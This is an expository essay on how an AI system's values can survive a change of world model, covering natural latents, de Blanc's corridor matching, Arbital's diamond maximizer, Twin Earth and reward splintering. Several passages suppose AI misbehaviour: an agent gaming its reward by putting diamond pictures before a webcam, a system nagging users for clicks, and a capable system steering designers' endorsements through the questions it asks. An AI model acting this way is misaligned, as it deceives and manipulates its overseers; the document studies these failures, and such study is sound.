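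Two models can make the same predictions without sharing the same features. Psychologists use factor models to explain people's scores on many tests by a few latent abilities. Suppose test scores predict half of the variation in one such ability, F. We can write F = P + E, where P is the part that the scores predict and E is the rest. In the standard model, with bell-shaped distributions, P − E explains the scores as well as P + E does, and the two have a correlation of zero. Two psychologists could therefore agree on every prediction about test scores and still use "verbal ability" for two uncorrelated quantities. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats the factor model as a minimal version of a generative neural network. This indeterminacy remains even if the analyst knows how many factors there are and has settled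 the more familiar question of how to rotate them.

Wentworth and Lorell rule it out with two conditions.

**Mediation.** A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

If a die may be loaded, earlier rolls help us predict later ones because they are evidence about the bias. Once we know the bias, the earlier rolls no longer help, so the bias is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators, since a good model should explain everything that links the two observations.

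A latent Λ is **redundant** over observations X₁ and X₂ if either one alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, we can tell a bike's colour from any small patch of a close-up photograph.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no information about the detailed state of another chunk some distance away.

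A game with marbles shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. A friend tosses a coin to choose between a box of red marbles and a box of blue ones, each with the same mixture of sizes. The friend draws a marble, puts it back, shakes the box and draws again. X₁ is the colour and size of the first marble, and X₂ is the colour and size of the second.

| Latent | Mediates? | Redundant? |
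|---|---|---|
| Colour of the box | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the box and today's weather | Yes | No |
| Colour and size of the first marble | Yes | No |
| A constant, which carries no information | No | Yes |

Only the colour of the box is natural. The weather isn't, because neither marble reveals it, and the size of the first marble isn't, because the second marble doesn't reveal it. The constant isn't natural either, because it leaves the matching colours unexplained and so fails to mediate.

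### When translation is guaranteed

**Theorem 1.** If Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Each of the three mediators in the table fixes the colour of the box, as any mediator must. If some value of a mediator left the colour open, each marble could be red or blue given that value. The two marbles are independent given the mediator's value, so the first could be red and the second blue. This is impossible because the colours always match.

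A natural latent therefore carries the least information of any mediator and the most information of any redundant latent. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he chose, if and only if her latent is natural.

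The "if" part follows from Theorem 1, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" part, X₁ is itself a mediator, because once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Bob might therefore have chosen Λᴮ = X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He might equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

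Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural. Even if he also keeps track of the weather or the sizes of the marbles, Alice's latent will still be recoverable from his. But if Alice's latent combines the box's colour with the weather, it may not be recoverable, because Bob may have ignored the weather.

The argument also shows how to carry out the translation. Given a value of Bob's latent, we pick any first marble that could occur with it and look at its colour. Whichever we pick, the colour is the same. If Alice has a utility function U over colours, she can apply it to the result. In the warm room example, X₁ and X₂ could be the readings of thermometers at opposite ends of the room. A new model that predicts the same readings and explains why they agree must contain enough information to recover the temperature, whether its basic terms are molecules or something else. This partly fills a gap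 in the first discussion of the room, where someone had to supply the translation t from outside.

### A thousand coin flips

Few real latents meet both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their theorems that allow for error. They measure the error in redundancy as the uncertainty, or entropy, that remains about the latent after one observation. Entropy is 0 bits if we are certain of the latent's value and 1 bit if two values are equally likely.

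In one worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Almost all of this comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction, so about 6% of the possible coins are too close to fair to predict the first median, and for those the uncertainty is nearly one bit.

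If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, Theorem 1 implies that someone who knows the mediator has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The factor of 2 allows for an error in each batch, but the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows the coin's exact bias.

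The bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of as 1,000 observations.

Neither of Carol's latents is natural in the strict sense. The median doesn't mediate, because we should expect about 900 heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first, but an almost even split after seeing 510, even though the median is the same in both cases. The exact bias does mediate, but we can't determine it from any finite number of flips. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. Temperature works much better because even a small chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, so we can round it very finely and still get the same value from different chunks.

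### When there is no natural latent

Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if a deterministic constraint, such as "the colours match", links the observations, and the observations are independent once we know the value they share.

Suppose we change the boxes so that 90% of the marbles in the red box are red and 90% of those in the blue box are blue. The two marbles' colours are still correlated, matching 82% of the time, but any combination can occur. No exact natural latent exists. The choice of box still mediates between the marbles, but seeing one marble leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which box it came from.

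Much of what people value seems closer to the mixed boxes than to the pure ones. A smile and a cheerful letter each suggest that someone is happy, but neither proves it. The pointers problem was first raised about values that concern things we may never be able to observe, whereas redundancy requires two separate observations that each reveal the thing. This seems the most serious obstacle to using natural latents to solve the pointers problem, which motivated them.

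Wentworth and Lorell could reply that X₁ and X₂ don't have to be things a person sees. They usually think of X₁ and X₂ as parts of the world separated in space or time, so the observations might be the detailed states of a stranger's brain at two moments. Happiness might well be redundant over those states. But then the person and the AI system would have to make the same predictions about brain states, and most people don't make predictions about brain states at all.

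Another option is to weaken the redundancy condition. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell claimed only that one agent could faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's, not that its latents would be a function of the other's. The weaker, "stochastic" definition requires only that once we have seen one observation, we learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Neither observation has to determine the latent. A reader of their work gave an example. In a cold bathroom you have goose pimples and the mirror is foggy, and in a warm one you have no goose pimples and the mirror is clear. If both change at about the same temperature, then once you have looked at the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know exactly what it is.

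Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, there is also an approximate deterministic one, which either observation nearly determines. In the bathroom example, this would be whether the temperature is above the point at which the mirror fogs. They published a proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how two outside researchers spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair that step, but they published a new proof on August 11, 2026. The two theorems on translation do not depend on either proof because they use the deterministic definition throughout.

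The bathroom example also shows that the feature two models share may be coarser than the feature a person values. A latent that records only whether the mirror is foggy doesn't help someone who prefers 24 °C to 22 °C. As with the orange, the old preference and the translation leave some of the finer alternatives unranked.

### Nearly the same predictions

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no two real agents do. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent latents.

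Someone sends a million random bits down a channel. If the channel works, the output is the same as the input. If it is broken, the output is a separate million random bits. Alice assigns a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, so about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent to the other's view, very little compared with a million-bit message. But their natural latents are very different. Alice's is the whole message, since she expects to read it at either end, while Bob's is a constant, because he thinks the two ends are unrelated. Both latents satisfy the naturality conditions with an error of around a billionth of a bit.

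In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that this was a defect. A short scientific paper can report an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, and its readers should then change their concepts drastically even though the paper contains little information. Alice and Bob also disagree about something important, so perhaps we should not expect them to share a concept. The reader suggested that a sensible agent would keep separate latents for "working" and "broken" and assign probabilities to each, instead of looking for one latent to cover both.

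These are good reasons to think the example is unlike the usual difference between two people, or between a person and an AI system, but they don't restore the guarantee. To restore it, Wentworth and Lorell considered measuring closeness differently, or assuming one true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. They also proved a bound on the disagreement for a latent constructed by resampling each observation given the others. In the channel example, agents who use this latent still disagree about how likely each of its values is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the message. Wentworth and Lorell call the general bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observations.

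### What the theorems offer in an ontological crisis

An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one. The two models' predictions therefore usually differ in some cases, and Theorem 2 may not apply when they do.

The theorem is less demanding than this suggests, because the agents have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind cases like the move from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory explains what links them, then any natural latent of the old theory survives as a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist could use this to check which of today's concepts are likely to outlast today's theories. But the guarantee covers only situations that the old theory predicted correctly, and the difficult cases for an agent's values are often ones that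 theory predicted wrongly or didn't cover.

The room with a supersonic wind is such a case. In ordinary rooms, the average squared speed of the molecules and their average squared speed relative to one another are almost the same quantity, so if one is an approximate natural latent, so is the other. They differ in the windy room, but both the old and the new model assign that room such a low probability that it has almost no effect on the entropies. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish between the two formulas. It can establish that "warm" has a counterpart in the new model without determining whether the windy room is warm. Of the three conditions for a preference to survive, natural latents can help with the first two but do little for the third.

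Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, because different divisions have different natural latents. For example, the two halves of a room at one moment share a temperature, but the same room today and next month may share only what stays constant, such as its shape. An agent that compared only distant times might have no use for the concept of temperature, even if the agent could predict the room perfectly.

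The theorems also do not establish that a latent in one place is the same property as a latent in another. A natural latent belongs to a particular set of observations, whereas the properties in Dietrich and List's weighing relation can apply to any number of alternatives. Redness may be natural over the parts of a marker pen and also over the parts of a car, but something has to make these two latents instances of one property. Wentworth and Lorell raised this question in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024). They proved a theorem about latents that remain natural when several distributions are mixed, but did not explain how it would apply to redness.

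Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory called condensation. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains that it has much the same aim as Wentworth's research, which is to explain how an agent should choose its latent variables. Eisenstat scores models by how well their latents organize the data for someone who may later need only part of it, whereas ordinary information theory is about storing all of the data as compactly as possible. He also gives conditions under which two models with good scores must use equivalent latents. Researchers are still working out how this relates to natural latents. Harwood's *Condensation* (2026) begins a detailed guide to the mathematics, covering the definitions and leaving the main theorems for a sequel.

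### Natural latents and human values

Even a perfect translation is useful only if people value natural latents, or things they can define in terms of those latents. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that most human concepts summarize the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts. If that is right, much of what people care about may be translatable. The hypothesis is empirical and the theorems do not prove it, but measured similarities between trained neural networks give it some support.

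Some values also do not seem to fit the idea that people value natural latents. A widow may treasure her wedding ring and have no interest in a perfect copy. She values the ring's history, and nobody could recover that history by examining the ring, so it is not redundant over the ring's parts. Meanwhile, most natural latents interest no one. For example, the two halves of a brick share a temperature, but we rarely care what it is.

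A latent can also be natural, and translate perfectly, without determining what an AI system should do. Suppose the owner of an old house believes it has a ghost. On nights when the ghost is restless, the stairs creak and the hall is cold. On nights when it is at peace, neither happens. The owner wants the ghost to be at peace. The AI system makes the same predictions about the stairs and the hall, but its model contains a loose window and the direction of the wind instead of a ghost. The ghost's restlessness is a natural latent over the creaking and the cold, so it must be a function of the system's latents. In this case, the ghost is restless exactly when the wind blows through the window.

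The system could now fix the window and report that the ghost is at peace. The owner might be pleased to have a warmer hall, but that was not what they wanted for the ghost. The theorem identifies whatever plays the ghost's role in predicting the creaks and the cold, but it doesn't follow that the owner should care about a window for the ghost's sake.

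## The view that carrying values over needs a further judgement

On one view, every change of ontology raises a question like that of the ghost and the window. Whether an agent has ranked states, properties or propositions, it must still decide which things in the new model to assign the old values to, a step called rebinding. De Blanc's 2011 procedure, the first detailed attempt to automate rebinding, uses only the structure of the two models.

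### Matching two corridors

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then makes an observation with a probability that depends on the new state.

The worked example is the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into the end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The procedure works as follows:

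1. Set up a map φ that takes each new state to one or more old states with certain probabilities, and a second map ψ in the other direction.
2. Test the maps on actions. Translate a place in the five-place corridor into the four-place one with φ, take a step there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should come close to what the five-place model itself predicts. Do the same starting from the four-place model.
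3. Test the maps on observations. What the agent expects to see in a new state should be close to what it expected to see in the old states that φ assigns to it, and similarly for ψ.
4. Add up the mismatches, using Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by their probabilities: U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s).

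De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, φ maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It maps the new second and fourth places to the old second and third, and splits the new third place about evenly between those two. The new utilities are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right end. If the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

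De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer: the agent should stop one place short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. This would be correct if there were a door at the left end and the designers wanted the agent to stand three steps from it. In the old corridor that was the right end, so they would have written the same utility function. In the new corridor they would want the agent in the fourth place, but the procedure sends it to the fifth, because the right end looks the same in both models. A better matching method would not help, since neither the models nor the utility function contains information about what the designers intended.

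De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Both models must have the same sensors and actions, and the paper leaves continuous models for later work. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing and upgrading ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution is treated as the true one.

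### The diamond maximizer

De Blanc's agent valued a state, but the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a test case in which the goal is a property. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through it. An agent with unlimited computing power is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond has an unusually precise definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the programmers don't have to explain anything as complicated as happiness.

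The programmers may still not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and favours the simpler ones. A program can predict a webcam's images perfectly without containing anything the programmers recognize as a diamond. If they reward the agent for images of diamonds instead, it can get the reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

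The programmers could avoid this problem by restricting the agent's hypotheses. Arbital describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. It can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any future it considers, so its goal is always defined.

None of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes our universe, so when it sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the outer world that contains this computer. It assigns no value to what we would call real diamonds, and its behavior is hard to predict.

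Letting the agent believe in quantum physics would not help if it still valued only diamond made of classical carbon. Suppose the agent is almost certain that the universe is made of quantum fields, and assigns a probability of one in a million to the classical world with the computer. One plan would produce a million tonnes of diamond if the universe is quantum, and none otherwise. Another would produce one gram in the classical world. Because quantum diamond counts for nothing, the first plan has an expected value of zero and the second a millionth of a gram, so the agent chooses the second.

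Stating the goal as a property did not prevent this. In Dietrich and List's terms, the weighing relation still ranks more diamond above less. The failure is in M(x), the step from an alternative to its properties, because nothing in the quantum description has the property as the programmers defined it. Common sense suggests that the agent should reinterpret a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, and a bond as a sharing of electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and offers no formula for solving it. An agent would probably meet the problem long before it discovered new physics, since even a more efficient way to represent diamonds could break the link between its goal and its model.

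The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to identify them in its new model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same difficulty identifying programmers as it has identifying diamonds.

Comments on Arbital's page object that the difficulty comes from the toy example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, but nobody expects that to work for real values. A system that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning process after a change in physics. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust along with its others.

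This objection fits today's AI systems well, because they learn their concepts from data. But a version of the problem remains when several features always occur together in the data. The data then cannot show which of them matters, just as a voting record could not show whether the voter cared about age or experience.

### An agent that keeps its first ontology

An agent might be able to avoid ontological crises altogether. In a 2011 post indexed under *Ontological Crisis* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked such crises by how dangerous they would be. He thought the worst outcome was a new utility function that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find it hard to notice the change.

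One reader replied that an agent whose beliefs and utility function share a single ontology can never abandon that ontology. The agent will explain surprising observations in the old terms if its hypotheses are varied enough, and become more and more confused if they aren't, but its utility function will still apply in both cases.

That is right, and AIXI-atomic is an example, since its fixed ontology spares it a crisis. But the reader also accepted that a utility function written by people might then stop corresponding to reality in the way they intended. This happens with the diamonds, so the designers still have a problem. AIXI-atomic meets the first condition for a preference to survive, because it can still rank everything it believes possible. It fails the second, because it used to prefer a room with a diamond ring in it to an empty room, and now it believes that neither contains any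 diamond.

A less rigid plan would let the agent build any model but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. Something would have to recognize those concepts in each new model, so this plan still needs the translation t.

### Rescuing the utility function

For agents that do accept the new physics, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, also by Yudkowsky, proposes a default rule. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, even where nobody would feel it. Scientists then show that heat is the kinetic energy of randomly moving particles. Some people might despair, believing that the universe contains only particles, which have no temperature, and that the feeling of heat is an illusion. Others might conclude that heat has been this energy all along, and go on valuing it.

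The second reaction is an example of rescuing the utility function. Its default rule is that if X turns out to be made of Y, you should value Y as you valued X, unless there is another reason not to. Anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still do so after learning what heat is.

Physics shows that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but it does not settle which reaction to this is correct. To justify despair, one must add that only basic ingredients can have value, which is a claim about what to value. The default rule is also a claim about what to value, and Arbital presents it as one.

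Consistency does not decide the matter either. Someone who loves warmth, and is confused after learning that it is the random motion of particles, could stop caring about warmth altogether or come to value that motion. Both resolutions are stable, since a person who had settled on either would see no reason to switch. Arbital therefore appeals to intuitions the person already has, such as that it would not be very sensible to end up valuing nothing. It also suggests imagining that you had grown up knowing the physics and that nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. Whatever you would have valued then is a good candidate for what to value now.

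Wei Dai takes the bleaker possibility more seriously. *Ontological crisis in humans* points out that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled way to translate their values. But evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, and there may be no principled translation. If so, nihilism might be justified. This argument casts doubt on values such as selfhood, where Dai expects trouble. It has less force for heat, because one physical quantity can replace the old concept in almost every use. The default rule even counts the room with the supersonic wind as cold, but only because physicists had already worked out which motion to identify with heat.

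Arbital's account gives less guidance when an old concept turns out to cover two things. For example, people might have valued the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers as a single kind of warmth, then learned that a chili has no more kinetic energy than any other vegetable at the same temperature, and that a chemical in it causes the burning on the tongue. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or that chilies never had what they cared about, and Arbital allows for either answer.

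A false theory can also lead people away from what they originally valued. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had come to believe that caloric made warmth good could look for its nearest counterpart in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests going back instead to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory, and rebinding those. It gives the same advice for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.

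But some moral theories don't depend on a factual mistake. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and is then troubled to realize that property is made of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges them with the air. She could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward, or she could keep her theory, accept that people can own atoms, and not worry about the exchange.

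Arbital leaves open which theories to keep. People are bad at constructing moral theories, and Arbital describes most existing ones as incoherent, evil or both. Yet much of what we prize most is also explicit theory, such as the principle that all sapient beings should have rights. That principle developed partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, so a rule that discarded every theory with mistaken origins might discard it too. Someone therefore has to choose which X to rescue before applying the default rule.

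### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even when X is clearly made of Y, Y may come in several kinds. In the diamond maximizer's old model, all carbon atoms were alike. In nuclear physics, carbon-12 and carbon-14 both have six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. Both form the same chemical bonds. The agent now has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for making diamonds.

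The choice can change the agent's preferences. An agent that counts atoms and one that weighs diamonds will rank any two piles the same way as long as all carbon atoms have the same mass. But they will disagree about 12 kg of carbon-12 diamond and 13 kg of carbon-14 diamond, because the carbon-12 pile has about 8% more atoms and the carbon-14 pile is about 8% heavier. An agent that wanted its diamonds to last would have a further reason to choose carbon-12, because half of any carbon-14 decays into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. Nothing in the old goal shows which of these considerations should count.

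Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. Their brains are structured like ours but have a smaller frontal cortex. They can plan and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language, in which phrases can be nested inside other phrases. We could know all of this and still disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. An engineer who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would be answering that question, perhaps without noticing.

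Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from these decisions. A formal method might transfer the agent's value at least to carbon-12, recognize carbon-14 as an edge case, and refer it to the programmers. This division looks sensible because methods that compare models, such as de Blanc's procedure or natural latents, are best suited to familiar cases, and people would have to judge only the rest. Its weak point is that if the method overlooks an edge case, it will decide that case by default.

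### Water on Twin Earth

Philosophers of language have found the same ambiguity in ordinary words. In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid that fills the oceans and falls as rain has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they discovered the liquid's chemistry.

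Putnam concluded that XYZ is not water. On this view, "water" applies to whatever has the same inner structure as the liquid on Earth, even if speakers don't know what that structure is. Two speakers could be in the same psychological state and still refer to different liquids. According to a University of Washington handout, the whole argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's position cannot support this intuition without essentialism, the doctrine that each natural kind has an underlying nature that makes it what it is.

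Alternatively, "water" could apply to anything that plays water's role, such as filling rivers and quenching thirst. On Earth the two readings pick out the same things, so a lifelong preference for water over other drinks fits both. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers counts as water only on the role-based reading. Similarly, the chili counts as hot if heat is whatever burns the tongue, but not if heat is the motion of particles.

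A theory of meaning alone would not settle what to value. Suppose Putnam is right and XYZ is not water. A thirsty visitor might still be delighted to find a lake of XYZ if it quenched thirst, and would conclude that water had only ever been a means to something else. A chemist who wanted to extract hydrogen from the lake would be disappointed. Both use the word "water" correctly, but they care about different properties of water.

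### Concepts that splinter

Concepts can also break down without any revolution in physics. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart, and the patient can be up and about the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing their patients' deaths.

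Model splintering is Armstrong's term for what happens when conditions change so much that old definitions no longer work. It becomes value splintering if a goal or reward depended on those definitions. Franklin and colleagues think that almost every human concept can splinter, because it refers to a collection of correlated features. The exceptions are concepts that mathematics can fully define. Diamond is close to being one, but its definition mentions carbon atoms, and that was enough to cause problems.

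The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a value, this is called value extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) applies the idea to the concept of mass after special relativity and to whether a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread shows a hot dog.

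Keeping "as much of its meaning as possible" requires an unstated judgement about which parts matter. A patient during a heart transplant has no heartbeat of their own and does not respond to anything, much like a dead person. Doctors count the patient as alive because the patient can recover, which they think matters more than the heartbeat. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition of death to change again if doctors learn to rebuild brains.

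*Reward splintering for AI design* considers how an AI system might detect such a problem by itself. Suppose the system earns a reward whenever a user clicks "I'm happy with that interaction", and it learns that users who click this also smile. Whether the reward is for clicks or for smiles makes a practical difference only once the system finds ways to get one without the other.

The post's test for this compares candidate reward functions. Each candidate r gets a weight f(r) = exp(−d − c), where d is its distance from the rewards in the training data and c is its complexity, so simple candidates that fit the data count most. If m(r) is the highest expected score the system could achieve by pursuing r alone, the amount of splintering is

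Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

This is the difference between pursuing each candidate separately and pursuing a weighted mixture of them. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of ½, and the system can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Clicks | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Give helpful answers | 12 | 12 |
| Nag users until they click | 20 | 0 |
| Tell jokes until users wander off | 0 | 20 |

If the system has learned only how to be helpful, it can score 12 on either candidate and on the mixture, so the difference is zero. Once it discovers nagging and jokes, it can score 20 on either candidate alone but still only 12 on the mixture, so the difference rises to 8. The system can treat a large difference as a sign that the purpose of its reward has become unclear.

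It could respond conservatively by choosing behaviour that no plausible candidate rates badly. In the table, that means giving helpful answers. But this caution depends on having the right candidates. If neither clicks nor smiles had anything to do with what the designers wanted, a compromise between them would not help.

Another response is to ask people, since the decision may be one that the system should not make for them. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. A separate word for their kind of happiness might be useful, but if an AI system is supposed to promote "happiness", a definition that leaves them out allows the system to sacrifice their happiness to other goals. The post suggests looking at why we value happiness, and using preferences about how to extend our values, such as for consistency and for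 respect for the individual.

Asking works less well as the system becomes better at predicting people. If the system knows that different questions would lead its designers to endorse different rewards, it chooses its own reward when it chooses what to ask. The designers could label some questions as manipulative and train it to avoid them, but a capable enough system could also predict, and so influence, those labels. The post accepts that people would then have nothing left to teach the system. It would have to extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

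## What an old ranking settles when alternatives or properties change

The number of new judgements a change of model requires depends on how much the old ranking already settles. For small examples, we can work this out exactly using Dietrich and List's definitions. The lifting argument, the treatment of replacement and the counts of cake rankings below are our own derivations.

### When every new alternative falls under an old one

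Let X be the old list of alternatives and X′ the new one, and let π be a map that takes each new alternative to the old one it falls under. Every refinement has such a map. For example, π takes both ways of dividing the orange to "dividing it".

Properties lift along this map: a new alternative x′ has a property exactly when π(x′) has it. The salient properties of x′ are then M(π(x′)), so the weighing relation gives

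x′ ≽ y′ if and only if M(π(x′)) ≥ M(π(y′)), that is, if and only if π(x′) ≽ π(y′).

The agent ranks any two new alternatives as it ranked the old ones they fall under, so the old ranking survives intact.

A utility function on states lifts just as easily, by U′(x′) = U(π(x′)), and yields the same ranking, so properties give no advantage here. The two agents also share a weakness, because each is indifferent between new alternatives that fall under the same old one. To care who gets the rind, the property-based agent needs a new property and the utility-based agent needs new utilities.

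A utility function handles an uncertain match between the old and new descriptions of the world slightly better than a weighing relation does. De Blanc's procedure matches the middle place of the longer corridor about equally to two old places and averages their utilities. A weighing relation only orders combinations of properties, so it cannot rank an even mixture of {sweet} and {healthy} until someone assigns numbers to them.

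Savage's theory doesn't use properties, but it can also be extended to a changing list. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends it to agents who come to split, merge or add states and outcomes. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may overlook tsunamis, or may think of "a tsunami" without asking which direction it comes from. From six axioms modelled on Savage's, Dietrich shows that outcomes that stay on the list keep their old utilities, except that the agent may multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Utilities of 0, 6 and 10 could become 1, 4 and 6, but not 1, 2 and 6.

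This rule excludes some agents whose rankings survive intact. Suppose someone sorts amounts of money into the intervals 0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and 30–100, and uses each interval's place in the order as its utility, giving utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the person then splits 20–30 in two, the top interval moves up to 5 while the bottom two stay at 1 and 2. The order is the same, but the person will now take bigger risks to reach the top interval, only because the list has grown.

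Dietrich's rule puts no limits on the utilities of the new parts when an outcome splits, and it doesn't settle the utility of the combined outcome when outcomes merge. If "rich and healthy" and "rich and ill" merge into "rich", the rule allows "rich" to have a higher utility than either part. A stricter condition, which Dietrich calls classical, makes the utility of "rich" a weighted average of the two, much as in Jeffrey's theory. But Dietrich doubts that this is realistic, since a person who can evaluate the finer outcomes has little reason to think in terms of the coarser one.

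### When the old alternatives disappear

In a replacement, X and X′ may have no members in common, and the new model does not include a map π. What happens to a property then depends on how we define it.

If a property is just its extension, it is a set of old alternatives, and no new alternative belongs to it. Taken literally, every new alternative x′ then lacks every property, so M(x′) = ∅, and by Axiom 1 (that only salient properties motivate) the agent is indifferent among all the new alternatives. It still has a ranking but no longer cares about anything, like the agent that assigned 0 to every list of velocities.

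Dietrich and List define properties by intension but note that their theorems also hold if properties are defined by extension. That is true for a fixed list of alternatives, but when the list is replaced, only an intension can carry over, and only if someone can apply it in the new ontology. "Makes a thermometer read above 20 °C" can be applied to a list of molecular velocities because physics predicts what the thermometer will do, but the diamond maximizer's criterion, a classical carbon atom bonded to four others, doesn't apply to quantum fields.

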